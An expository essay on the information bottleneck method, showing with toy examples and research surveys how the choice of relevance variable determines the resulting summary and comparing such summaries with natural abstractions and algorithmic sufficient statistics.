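# How the choice of relevance variable shapes information bottleneck abstractions, and how they compare with natural latents

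## What a bottleneck abstraction is, and what would make one natural

The information bottleneck method compresses one variable, X, into a shorter summary, T, that keeps as much information as possible about a second variable, Y. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) to define "relevant information" mathematically. Researchers have since used it to cluster English words, sort documents, study how nerve cells encode stimuli and train neural networks. Y is called the relevance variable because it determines which details of X the summary keeps, and the user has to choose it beforehand.

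A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that a wide range of minds would come to use. Temperature is a plausible example, since almost anyone who wants to predict what a pot of water will do ends up tracking its temperature and ignoring the individual molecules. The summaries a bottleneck produces may not be natural, because they depend on the relevance variable Y. Two people who pick different relevance variables can get different summaries of the same X, and then neither summary looks like something all minds would converge on. How serious this problem is depends on details of the method that take some information theory to explain.

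### Entropy, mutual information and sufficient statistics

Entropy measures the average number of bits a source produces per symbol. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a source that emits the letter a nine times in ten and b otherwise has only 0.469 bits per letter. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains why by counting the likely messages. A long message of N letters from this source contains very nearly 0.9N copies of a, and there are only about 2 to the power 0.469N such messages, so a thousand letters fit into roughly 469 bits.

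Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the entropy left in X once Y is known. In Witten's illustration, Alice sends letters to Bob over a noisy telephone line. Suppose each letter is a or b with equal probability, and the line swaps one in ten for the other letter at random. Before listening, Bob is missing 1 bit per letter. After listening, he is still missing 0.469 bits per letter, because he can't tell which letters are wrong.

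Mutual information is the difference I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is 0.531 bits here. It is the amount Bob learns about Alice's letter from what he hears. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

The bottleneck also relies on relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is written D(P ‖ Q) and equals Σ p log₂(p/q), where P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis. Suppose it rains on nine days in ten and a forecaster always announces an 18 percent chance of rain. The divergence is 1.79 bits per day, so each day the actual record becomes, on average, about three and a half times less probable under the forecast relative to the true distribution. If the forecaster announces 82 percent instead, the divergence is only 0.036 bits per day, and the record takes about four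 weeks to become half as probable under the forecast as under the true distribution.

A sufficient statistic of X for Y is a function of X that keeps all the information X carries about Y. For example, suppose a region has four equally common kinds of morning sky: clear, hazy, cloudy and black. The probability of rain by evening is 0.1 after a clear or hazy sky and 0.9 after a cloudy or black one. Let X be the sky and Y the rain. The sky has 2 bits of entropy and carries 0.531 bits of information about rain. A record of only whether the sky was light (clear or hazy) or dark (cloudy or black) has 1 bit of entropy and still carries all 0.531 bits about rain, so it is sufficient.

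The full sky is trivially sufficient too, so statisticians also define the coarsest sufficient statistic. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines a sufficient statistic as minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. Light-or-dark is minimal, but the full sky is not, because one cannot recover "hazy" from "light".

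### What rate-distortion theory leaves open

Lossless compression cannot use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. Compressing further loses information, and rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, describes the best possible tradeoff between bits and accuracy. It starts from a distortion function d(x,t), which measures how bad it is to let t stand in for x. The rate I(X;T) is the number of bits per symbol that the summary T carries about the original X. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average distortion is at most D. For example, if each wrong toss in a record of fair coin tosses has a distortion of 1, a perfect record needs 1 bit per toss, while a record that averages one error in ten tosses needs only 0.531 bits per toss.

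All of this takes the distortion function d as given. For a photograph of a printed page, d might be the squared error in the brightness of each pixel, and the code would then use many of its bits to record the grain of the paper. If d instead counted misread letters, the code would discard the grain first. The theory offers no reason to prefer either choice. Tishby and colleagues object that, because the distortion function determines which features of X survive, picking one arbitrarily is "an arbitrary feature selection".

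In the cases that motivated the information bottleneck, nobody could write down the right distortion function. For a protein's sequence, that would require knowing which features determine the protein's shape, and for a nerve cell's firing, which features carry the message. For sounds, the right function would depend on the listener's auditory system and even on what the listener heard in early life.

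### The remedy: a second variable

Their way out rests on the fact that in many such problems a second variable is already on record. Biologists have databases that pair protein sequences with three-dimensional structures, and neuroscientists record a stimulus together with the response. If the joint distribution p(x,y) is available, and X and Y are not independent, one can skip the distortion function and choose the encoder p(t|x), the rule that assigns each x to a summary value t, to minimize

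I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

I(T;X) measures how many bits the summary T uses to describe X, and I(T;Y) measures how much information T keeps about Y. The trade-off parameter β sets how many extra bits of description are justified by one more bit about Y. T depends on Y only through X, so I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y). Papers differ on which term β multiplies. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) puts it in front of the description term, so its β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace essentially the same optimization problem back to a 1975 paper by Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner, who used it to study a question about the information that two variables have in common.

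Tishby and colleagues proved that the best encoder has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β),

with the divergence in bits (with natural logarithms the 2 becomes e). Its parts do the following:

- D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] compares two forecasts of Y: the one available to somebody who knows x exactly, and the one available to somebody who knows only t. The worse t is as a substitute, the less often x goes there.
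- β sets how sharply that penalty bites. At β = 0 it has no effect, and one might as well send every x to a single point.
- p(t) is the overall frequency of t. It favors summary values that are already in heavy use, which keeps the description short.
- Z(x,β) only makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1.

The formula is circular, because the encoder depends on p(y|t), which is the average forecast over all the x that the encoder sends to t. One solves it by starting from a guess and updating the encoder, the frequencies and the forecasts in turn until they stop changing. Tishby and colleagues showed that this procedure converges, but warned that the answer need not be unique. Two learners with the same X, Y and β may therefore reach different summaries if they start from different guesses.

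The encoder formula is the standard solution of a rate-distortion problem, with the divergence in place of d(x,t). *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) gives a compact derivation. Because T depends on X alone, the divergence averaged over all pairs of x and t equals H(Y|T) − H(Y|X). Since I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) and I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), this average also equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about Y that the summary lost. The encoder can't change I(X;Y), so maximizing I(T;Y) is the same as minimizing the average divergence. The bottleneck is therefore rate-distortion theory with that divergence as its distortion measure, which follows from p(x,y) and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

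Tishby and colleagues rightly emphasize that the joint distribution p(x,y) determines the distortion measure, but this depends on choosing mutual information as the measure of relevance. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the bottleneck coincides with an older coding problem, in which one compresses a noisy observation to recover the hidden source behind it, provided that the penalty for a forecast is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A different penalty, such as one for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, would give a different distortion measure from the same p(x,y). Once mutual information is chosen, the remaining choices are Y and β.

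Zaidi and colleagues give a closed-form solution for a pair of binary variables, which applies to the four skies because only whether a sky is light or dark matters for rain. The best summary has two values, one for the light pair of skies and one for the dark pair, and β controls how reliably each sky gets the value for its own pair.

| β | Skies that get their own pair's label | I(T;X), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
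|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.56 | half (pure chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.81 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 2.72 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| limit of large β | all | 1 | 0.53 |

When β is below 1.56, the best summary keeps no information about the sky. Even the most efficient description gives at most 0.64 bits about rain for each bit it keeps about the sky, which is too little to justify keeping any at such a low β. At β = 1.81, the chance of rain is 82 percent given the label "dark" and 90 percent given a cloudy sky. The formula here uses the two divergences from the forecasting example, 0.036 and 1.79 bits, and gives odds of nine to one in favor of the right label.

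With richer variables, β also controls how many features the summary has. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian (their joint distribution is a multidimensional bell curve), Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that the best summary is a noisy projection of X onto certain directions. These directions and their order depend on the joint statistics of X and Y, and therefore on the choice of Y. As β grows, the summary includes more of them, one at a time. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's example, X has four directions, and knowing Y leaves 10, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the variance along them unexplained. The directions enter at β = 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10, respectively.

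### Which values of X merge

The encoder formula depends on x only through its forecast p(y|x), so two values of X with the same forecast are encoded the same way at every β. In the example, no β will separate clear from hazy. Tishby and colleagues wrote that the method is pushed toward arbitrarily detailed summaries as β grows without limit, but the added detail never distinguishes values with the same forecast.

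Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, found that in the limit of large β, the bottleneck merges two values x and x′ exactly when p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every y. They remarked that it was not obvious whether the iterative procedure still worked in that limit. Domb's paper, which collects the classical facts with short proofs, shows that the encoder formula becomes a hard assignment in the limit, placing each x in one group with certainty.

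The resulting groups are the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y. Grouping by forecast loses no information about Y, because once the forecast is known, learning which x produced it adds nothing about Y. No lossless summary can be coarser. If T loses no information about Y, the average divergence is zero, and since divergences are never negative, each one must be zero. Every x with label t then has the same forecast as t, so the label determines the forecast. The grouping by forecast can therefore be computed from any lossless summary, as minimality requires.

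Shalizi and Crutchfield recognized this merging rule from their own field, computational mechanics, and from the philosophy of science. In computational mechanics, a causal state is a set of past histories of a process that all give the same distribution over its future. In the philosophy of science, Wesley Salmon, in books of 1971 and 1984 on scientific explanation, grouped the possible conditions of an event by the probability they give to it and called the result the statistical relevance basis. The three constructions coincide for inputs and outputs without memory. Salmon was trying to explain causation and had no interest in compression, and apparently nobody had noticed that his partition was also the most compact lossless predictor. The agreement between people with such different aims is at least suggestive.

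The large-β limit matters for naturalness because it removes most of the arbitrary choices. Shalizi and Crutchfield call both the linear trade-off and the value chosen for β *ad hoc*. They recommend the bottleneck for practical lossy compression, and causal states for representing the intrinsic structure of a natural process. In the limit, the joint distribution of X and Y uniquely determines the partition, with no β to set and no dependence on a starting guess.

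In this limit, two skies with rain probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101 stay separate. Forecasts almost never match exactly in real data, so the strict rule may merge very little. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also point out that, outside one special family of distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. They present the bottleneck as a relaxation of minimal sufficiency that allows randomness in the encoder and some loss of information about Y. A mind with limited memory would presumably need that relaxation, and therefore some value of β.

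### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The idea that some summaries are natural has its most developed form in the work of John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed that work and separated two claims that are easy to run together:

- The Universality Hypothesis: natural abstractions exist, in the sense that many cognitive systems learn similar ones.
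- The Redundant Information Hypothesis: these abstractions are functions of information that is redundant or conserved.

Their example is a rotating gear. One observer may track its speed of rotation and another its temperature, but no observer tracks the thermal jitter of one particular atom. Universality means that all these observers choose from the same small, roughly discrete set of quantities, which includes speed and temperature but not an arbitrary weighted sum of the two. Redundancy is a proposed explanation of why a quantity belongs to the set. One can estimate the gear's speed of rotation from any small patch, by averaging the motion of the atoms there and allowing for the distance to the axle, but one cannot estimate a single atom's thermal jitter from patches elsewhere in the gear.

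The claims are logically independent. Minds could converge for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and a redundant quantity could be one that no mind uses. Only the Redundant Information Hypothesis refers to a mathematical form, and that form contains no relevance variable. Lang and colleagues see a similar motivation in one variant of the bottleneck, which penalizes the entropy of T instead of I(T;X), but that variant still needs a relevance variable Y. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since made redundancy part of an exact definition that does not need a relevance variable.

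Lang and colleagues found mixed evidence for universality. Image-recognition networks trained separately often develop similar internal circuits, and nerve cells tuned to lines of a particular orientation occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. But some features appear in one network and not in similar ones, and networks trained on the same family of algebra problems learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order. When they wrote, no theorem implied any version of the hypothesis.

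They also point out that information theory is a crude way to decide whether two minds have "the same" abstraction. A scrambled copy of a message can carry exactly the same information as the message but be infeasible to decode in practice. The encoder formula has the same limitation, since it determines which values of X are grouped together but not how a mind would represent the groups. So for bottleneck summaries, "the same" can only mean that each is computable from the other in principle.

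Lang and colleagues concede that which abstractions are useful depends on what one needs to predict. But they argue that most cognitive systems need to predict similar things, because most details of the world are lost before they reach anyone. A mouse running from a cat has no use for the motion of each of the cat's hairs, since those motions never affect the mouse in a way it could foresee. The cat's position and heading do affect it, and they would matter just as much to an animal with quite different goals. In bottleneck terms, different minds may have different relevance variables that still lead them to merge the same values of X. This is an empirical claim, which the mathematics does not guarantee. Speech challenges it, since one listener may want the words while another wants to know who is talking.

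Physicists have an older version of the same dispute, about macrostates. A macrostate, such as a gas at a given pressure and volume, groups together an enormous number of molecular arrangements, and physicists have long argued over whether the grouping is a fact about the gas or about the observer. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that it is both. The observer's choice of what to measure is subjective, but the system's dynamics then determine a unique coarsest partition that predicts those measurements as well as possible. Different choices sometimes lead to the same macrostates. For a fixed quantity of an ideal gas, measuring pressure and volume gives the same macrostates as measuring temperature and entropy. For other pairs of measurements, one partition may be finer than the other, or the two may be impossible to rank. The bottleneck has the same structure, with Y in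 place of the measurements. Whoever applies the method chooses Y, and p(x,y) then leaves nothing else to choose. This raises the question of whether a summary defined relative to Y can still be natural.

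## A speech signal with two relevance variables: words and speaker

Tishby and colleagues introduced the relevance variable with an example from speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound it came from, so somebody who wants only the words can compress a recording enormously without losing any of them. But the transcript is the right relevance variable only for speech recognition. To identify who is talking, they suggest using the speaker's identity instead, which makes different features of the same recording relevant. The right variable for text also depends on the task. Part-of-speech labels suit a grammar checker, while a search engine that handles ambiguous words needs their dictionary senses.

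### Eight recordings

A toy version can be solved exactly. Each recording contains one word, yes or no, spoken by one of two people, with or without a background hum. The word A, the speaker B and the hum C are independent fair bits, so the whole recording X has eight equally likely values and 3 bits of entropy. One possible relevance variable, Y1, is a typist's transcript, which is wrong one time in ten. Another, Y2, is a witness's guess at who spoke, which is wrong one time in five.

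If Y is the transcript, the forecast p(y|x) depends only on the word. The four "yes" recordings share one forecast and the four "no" recordings share another, so the summary cannot depend on the speaker or the hum. The problem is then the same as in the four skies example, with the same numbers. The summary is empty until β passes 1.56. As β increases further, the summary records the word more reliably, and it carries at most 0.53 bits about the transcript.

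If Y is the witness's guess, the forecast depends only on the speaker. Each bit of description yields at most 0.36 bits about the guess, compared with 0.64 for the transcript, because the witness errs more often than the typist. Both figures are (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The summary therefore stays empty until β exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.78. It never carries more than 0.28 bits about the guess.

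These two summaries share no information, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. One depends only on the word and the other only on the speaker, and the word and the speaker are independent.

A listener may care about both the word and the speaker. With Y = (Y1, Y2), the bottleneck objective splits into a part for each, because the two are independent, and each part has the same solution as before. The summary starts to include the word once β reaches 1.56 and the speaker once β reaches 2.78, by which point the word can already be recovered correctly 99 percent of the time. The summary never includes the hum, since neither variable depends on it.

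The order in which the word and the speaker enter also depends on the choice of Y. Suppose three witnesses independently guess the speaker, each wrong one time in five, and Y contains all three guesses along with the transcript. A bit about the speaker now yields up to 0.66 bits about the guesses, so the speaker enters at β = 1.51, ahead of the word, even though the recordings are the same.

We still have to choose a relevance variable, because asking the summary to be informative about everything, by setting Y = X, does not yield an abstraction. The objective I(T;X) − β I(T;Y) becomes (1 − β) I(T;X), so the best summary is empty when β is below 1 and a complete copy of the signal, hum included, when β is above 1. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes the same difficulty in neural networks that learn by reconstructing their own input. Such a network has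 to keep every input distinguishable, so compression is much harder than it is for a network that only has to predict a label.

| Relevance variable | What the summary keeps at large β | Groups of recordings | Bits about Y | β at which each bit enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcript (Y1) | word | 2 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| witness's guess (Y2) | speaker | 2 | 0.28 | 2.78 |
| both | word and speaker | 4 | 0.81 | 1.56, then 2.78 |
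| the recording itself (X) | word, speaker and hum | 8 | 3 | all at 1 |

### Naming what to ignore

In practice a clean relevance variable is often missing. The only labels at hand may reflect several things at once, and it may be easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant. For such cases Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, add a variable that the summary should carry as little information about as possible. With Y⁺ for the relevance variable and Y⁻ for the variable to ignore, the encoder minimizes

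I(T;X) − β [I(T;Y⁺) − γ I(T;Y⁻)],

where γ sets how heavily information about Y⁻ counts against the summary. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary bottleneck.

In the toy example, let Y⁺ be the transcript together with the witness's guess, let Y⁻ be the guess of a second, equally unreliable witness, and set γ = 1. The quantity in brackets then equals the information T has about the transcript given the first witness's guess. Recording the speaker can't increase it, so the summary keeps only the word, however large β gets. If Y⁻ is instead a second typist's transcript, the summary keeps only the speaker. The two summaries again have nothing in common, even though X and Y⁺ are the same in both cases.

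The method does help when the user knows what to ignore. Chechik and Tishby tried to separate messages from two newsgroups on very similar subjects, IBM PC hardware and Mac hardware, by first clustering the 2,000 most frequent words. Using messages from science newsgroups as Y⁻ raised the average accuracy from about 55 to about 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. They are candid that a different irrelevance variable amounts to a different question about the data. The user of this variant therefore has to choose Y⁻ and γ as well as Y⁺ and β. Globerson, Chechik and Tishby (2012), in *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction with Irrelevance Statistics*, apply the idea to continuous features and to photographs of faces, which one can sort by person or by expression. They put the general problem in one line: 'The "noise" in one analysis is the "signal" for another.'

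### The objection

The case against treating bottleneck summaries as natural abstractions can be set out as an argument:

1. A natural abstraction of X is a summary that a wide range of minds would come to use.
2. The bottleneck summary of X depends on Y, and two choices of Y can give summaries with no information in common.
3. Nothing in the method selects Y.
4. Therefore, the fact that a summary solves a bottleneck problem is no reason to expect many minds to use it.

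The conclusion doesn't imply that bottleneck summaries are unnatural. The word in a recording could well be a natural abstraction, and a bottleneck with the transcript as Y finds it. To show that bottleneck summaries vary from mind to mind in practice, we would also need to assume or show that minds differ a lot in what they have to predict.

There are three ways to reply:

- Let the system supply Y. Perhaps X comes with a privileged second variable, such as its distant surroundings or its own future, that no user has to pick.
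- Use many relevance variables. Perhaps any mind with enough different things to predict ends up with much the same summary, whatever the exact list.
- Replace Y by redundancy. Perhaps one can define natural abstractions by how many parts of the world carry the same information, with no relevance variable at all.

The rest of this section is about using many relevance variables.

### Why many tasks might lead to one summary

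The basic reason for optimism is Lang and colleagues' argument that most minds have to predict similar things. Their universality claim also makes premise 1 look too strict, because the claim only requires minds to draw on the same small stock of abstractions. A listener who tracks the word and a listener who tracks the speaker meet that requirement, as long as nobody tracks the hum. Lang and colleagues also claim that general-purpose systems can learn any abstraction in the stock when they need it. For example, someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but learns it from very few examples once it snows.

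Lang and colleagues admit that a common stock is not very reassuring by itself, since two minds' selections from it might barely overlap. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason to expect more overlap. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. One cause it suggests is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations are competent for many tasks than for few, so different models should become more alike as they take on more tasks.

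There are 4,140 ways to sort the eight recordings into groups. Of these, 225 lose no information about the transcript, because they never put a "yes" in the same group as a "no". There are also 225 that lose no information about the witness's guess, and 16 groupings lose no information about either. Only one grouping allows the recording to be reproduced exactly, the one that puts each recording in its own group.

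So the hypothesis is right about the numbers, but the count has two limitations. First, it shrinks toward the grouping that abstracts nothing, so something other than competence has to push minds toward coarse summaries. For neural networks, Huh and colleagues suggest a bias toward simple solutions, which grows with the size of the network. In the bottleneck, the description term plays this role. Second, the count only compares a list of tasks with a longer list that contains it. Two minds with entirely different tasks each compress to the coarsest grouping that serves their own tasks, and these groupings may be as different as word and speaker. Even fifty tasks that depend only on the word give a mind no reason to represent the speaker.

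Two recordings can share a group only if they lead to the same forecast on every task. Two minds with unlimited capacity therefore form the same summary exactly when their full sets of tasks distinguish between the same recordings, even if the two sets share no task.

### When different tasks force the same summary

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind. In their setup, the state of the world is a point in D-dimensional space, whose coordinates might be the amounts of food and water on offer. An agent gets a stream of noisy observations of the point, possibly scrambled by a complicated but reversible sensory process. Each task is a yes-or-no question about whether the point lies on a given side of a flat boundary. The agent is optimal if it gives the correct probability for every question.

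They show that if there are at least D tasks, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space, then the agent's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the point itself. The proof recovers this estimate from the agent's answers. Suppose that after averaging 25 observations, the error along each axis has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent gives an 84 percent probability that the point lies to the right of a line, its estimate must be 0.1 to the right of that line, because a normally distributed variable has an 84 percent chance of being below the value one standard deviation above its mean. Each answer therefore gives the estimate's distance from one boundary, and D distances in independent directions fix a point. The observations have to be noisy, because without noise every probability would be 0 or 1 and the answers would not give distances.

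This theorem makes the many-tasks reply precise and answers the objection for the cases it covers. Two agents with completely different questions must encode the same estimate if each agent's questions span the space. The number of questions matters much less than their directions. A thousand parallel boundaries constrain the agent in only one dimension, just as fifty tasks about the word do. The theorem assumes optimal agents, but Vafidis and colleagues show that an agent with independent errors that average to zero still comes close, and the discrepancy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on such tasks, and the networks learned the predicted representations.

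The theorem is about what information an agent holds, and much less about the form in which the agent holds it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) looked for convergence in that form. Small transformers learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross, but were given only arbitrary city codes and never the coordinates. Networks that learned only one of the seven kinds of question arranged the cities internally in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like structures and the compass task produced scattered clusters. A linear readout could still recover the coordinates from most of these networks, so they held much the same information in different forms.

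Networks trained on more tasks also developed more similar representations. Park used centered kernel alignment, a score of up to 1 for how well two networks agree on which items are similar, to compare networks with no tasks in common. The average score rose as the number of tasks per network increased from one to three, and leveled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks had also learned their tasks well, so poor performance does not explain their lower scores.

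Park's experiment is the cleanest test so far of whether different relevance variables can lead to one representation, and the result is encouraging. But all seven tasks are functions of the same two coordinates, so they overlap by construction. The experiment shows that networks learn a shared representation when their tasks allow one, but it can't show that the tasks of real minds overlap. Park also calls the evidence partial, since it comes from one architecture and a synthetic world.

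A follow-up experiment bears on the claim that general-purpose minds can pick up a missing abstraction when they need it. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned them through the angle task alone, but not if it had learned them through the distance task alone. Among networks that learned the new cities through two tasks, errors in reading off their coordinates were nearly ten times larger if one of the tasks was distance. A network that had these cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others. So it seems that, at least for small transformers, two networks that agree on the old parts of the world may represent a new part differently, depending on which task they learn it through.

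### Evidence from large models

Large models have much more varied tasks, but nobody controls which ones, and the evidence is harder to interpret. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks from a standard benchmark were also more similar to each other. They also found that better language models align better with vision models, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images. They measured alignment as the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the alignment between language and vision reached only 0.16. They left open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement.

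Two findings suggest that the choice of task still matters a good deal in such models. Huh and colleagues note that models trained on images and captions together align unusually well with language models, but that the alignment drops after further training on a standard image-classification task, as one would expect if a narrow relevance variable pulls a model away from the common representation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training objective is a crucial factor in whether two models with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on another. Vision models trained without labels were more consistent than image classifiers or models trained on images and text.

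Researchers also dispute whether the measured convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated models. Wider models score higher by chance because their representations have more dimensions relative to the number of test items. Deeper models score higher because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which items correspond, and corrected for it. After the correction, similarity largely stopped growing with model size for measures of overall geometry, including centered kernel alignment. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbors, though not on how close.

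Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Park's result is less exposed to the problem, because Park compared networks of the same architecture layer by layer, and chance inflation should affect one-task and three-task networks alike.

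Agreement about neighbors, which survives the correction, is arguably more relevant to the bottleneck than agreement about distances, because a bottleneck summary only sorts values of X into groups. Still, 0.16 leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

### What the tasks must have in common

Minds can agree on a summary without sharing any task, as long as each mind's tasks cover the same aspects of the world. This condition is hard to meet. A dictation program and a lock that opens to its owner's voice both process speech, but each could do its job perfectly while discarding everything the other needs. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems may not converge, since they might find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality, and restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They also note that minds with different senses may lack the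 information to converge. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its color, and a model that has seen only transcripts cannot learn what a speaker sounds like.

The tasks must also leave something out, which in the toy example is the hum. If some listener needs the hum too, perhaps to find a faulty microphone, the joint summary is the whole recording. All minds with that list of tasks would agree, but only because none of them had abstracted anything. Adding tasks makes agreement more likely but abstraction less likely, so the reply works only if the common summary stops growing, as tasks are added, well before it contains everything. Lang and colleagues' argument about noise is a reason to think this happens for most physical detail.

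Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun review methods that compress recorded data for future tasks that nobody has specified yet. Most of these methods assume that two views of the same thing, such as two altered copies of a photograph, each contain nearly everything the tasks will need, so the method can discard whatever the views do not share. This assumption takes the place of a relevance variable, but it can fail. For example, the information that a video and its soundtrack share may be enough to recognize an object but not to track its movement. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun expect the assumption to become less useful as people build single models for many different tasks. When it fails, some researchers recommend training the model to retain more information about its input, which is the reverse of a bottleneck.

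To keep the same information, limited minds need roughly similar priorities as well as similar coverage. At β = 1.53, a listener who must predict one transcript and three witnesses' guesses keeps only the speaker, while a listener who must predict three transcripts and one guess keeps only the word. Both listeners have tasks of both kinds, and with a large enough β they would keep the same two bits.

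## A string of coin tosses compressed with no relevance variable

If the choice of Y causes the trouble, one could drop Y and compress X using only the regularities in X, as ordinary file compressors do. Such task-independent compression seems a promising route to natural abstractions, because two minds that find the shortest description of the same data might find the same regularities in it.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 700 heads, in no noticeable order. Writing out the record, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code is shorter:

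- The model part gives the number of heads. There are 1,001 possible counts, so this takes about 10 bits.
- The index gives the record's position in a numbered list of all the strings with exactly 700 heads. The list has about 2 to the power 876 entries, so this takes about 876 bits.

The total is 886 bits, 114 fewer than writing the string out. The model part holds the structure, which is the coin's bias toward heads of about seven to three. The index holds the noise, since nothing about the coin explains why this string came up instead of another with 700 heads. A string with 500 heads would need 995 bits for the index and 10 for the count, 5 more than writing it out.

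The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing hypotheses. One picks the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D given H. The rule penalizes overfitting because a hypothesis that spells out the whole record takes 886 bits to state, even though it leaves nothing for the index to specify.

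### From counts to any regularity

The number of heads is only one kind of regularity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), covers every kind that a computer could exploit. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A program that unpacks the two-part code prints the coin record, so the record's complexity is at most 886 bits plus a constant for the unpacking instructions. There are far fewer short programs than strings with 700 heads, so at most about one in a thousand of those strings has an index that can be shortened by 10 bits. We assume that this record is typical.

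Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, generalize the two-part code accordingly. A model of x is now any finite set S of strings that contains x. The model part is the shortest program that computes S, with length K(S), and the index takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The two parts together describe x, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + a constant.

The set S is optimal if the two sides are equal up to a constant, meaning that describing x by way of S takes at most a constant number of extra bits. A shortest program for an optimal set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic of x, and the shortest of these is the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. It plays the same role as the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y, but it is judged by whether it allows a shortest description of x instead of by how well it predicts Y. For the coin record, the set of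 all strings with 700 heads is optimal, and its program contains little more than the number 700.

### Where structure ends

Kolmogorov proposed a function that shows how much each extra bit of model buys. The structure function h(α) is the smallest value of log₂|S| among the sets that contain x and have a program of at most α bits. These are some of the models available for the coin record, leaving out the constants:

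| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| any string of 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| strings with 700 heads | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| the same, with the first 100 bits of the index | 110 | 776 | 886 |
| this string alone | 886 | 0 | 886 |

The first 10 bits of model shorten the index by 124 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one, because the extra bits just describe noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, take the point where this begins as the boundary between meaningful information and noise. The data determine this point, which is an advantage over the bottleneck at finite β, where someone has to decide how much a bit of structure is worth.

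They also proved that, at each level of complexity, the smallest set containing x fits x about as well as any set that simple can, to within a logarithmic margin. A set fits x well if x has no simple property that most of the set's members lack. This result is a strong justification for minimizing description length, because no algorithm can compute the fit itself or even steadily approximate it.

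However, the boundary between structure and noise can fall anywhere. Some strings have no good model much simpler than the string itself, so nearly the whole string counts as structure. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) note that random experiments with simple rules almost never produce such strings, and they regard whether such strings occur in the real world as a philosophical question.

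### The same record in the bottleneck

The bottleneck needs a joint distribution of X and Y, so suppose the coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Let X be the 1,000 tosses and Y some further tosses of the same coin. Every record with 700 heads then gives the same forecast for Y, with a 701/1,002 probability that the next toss is heads. Records with different counts of heads give different forecasts, so the count is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y. At large β, the bottleneck keeps exactly this count, which is also what the model part of the two-part code contains.

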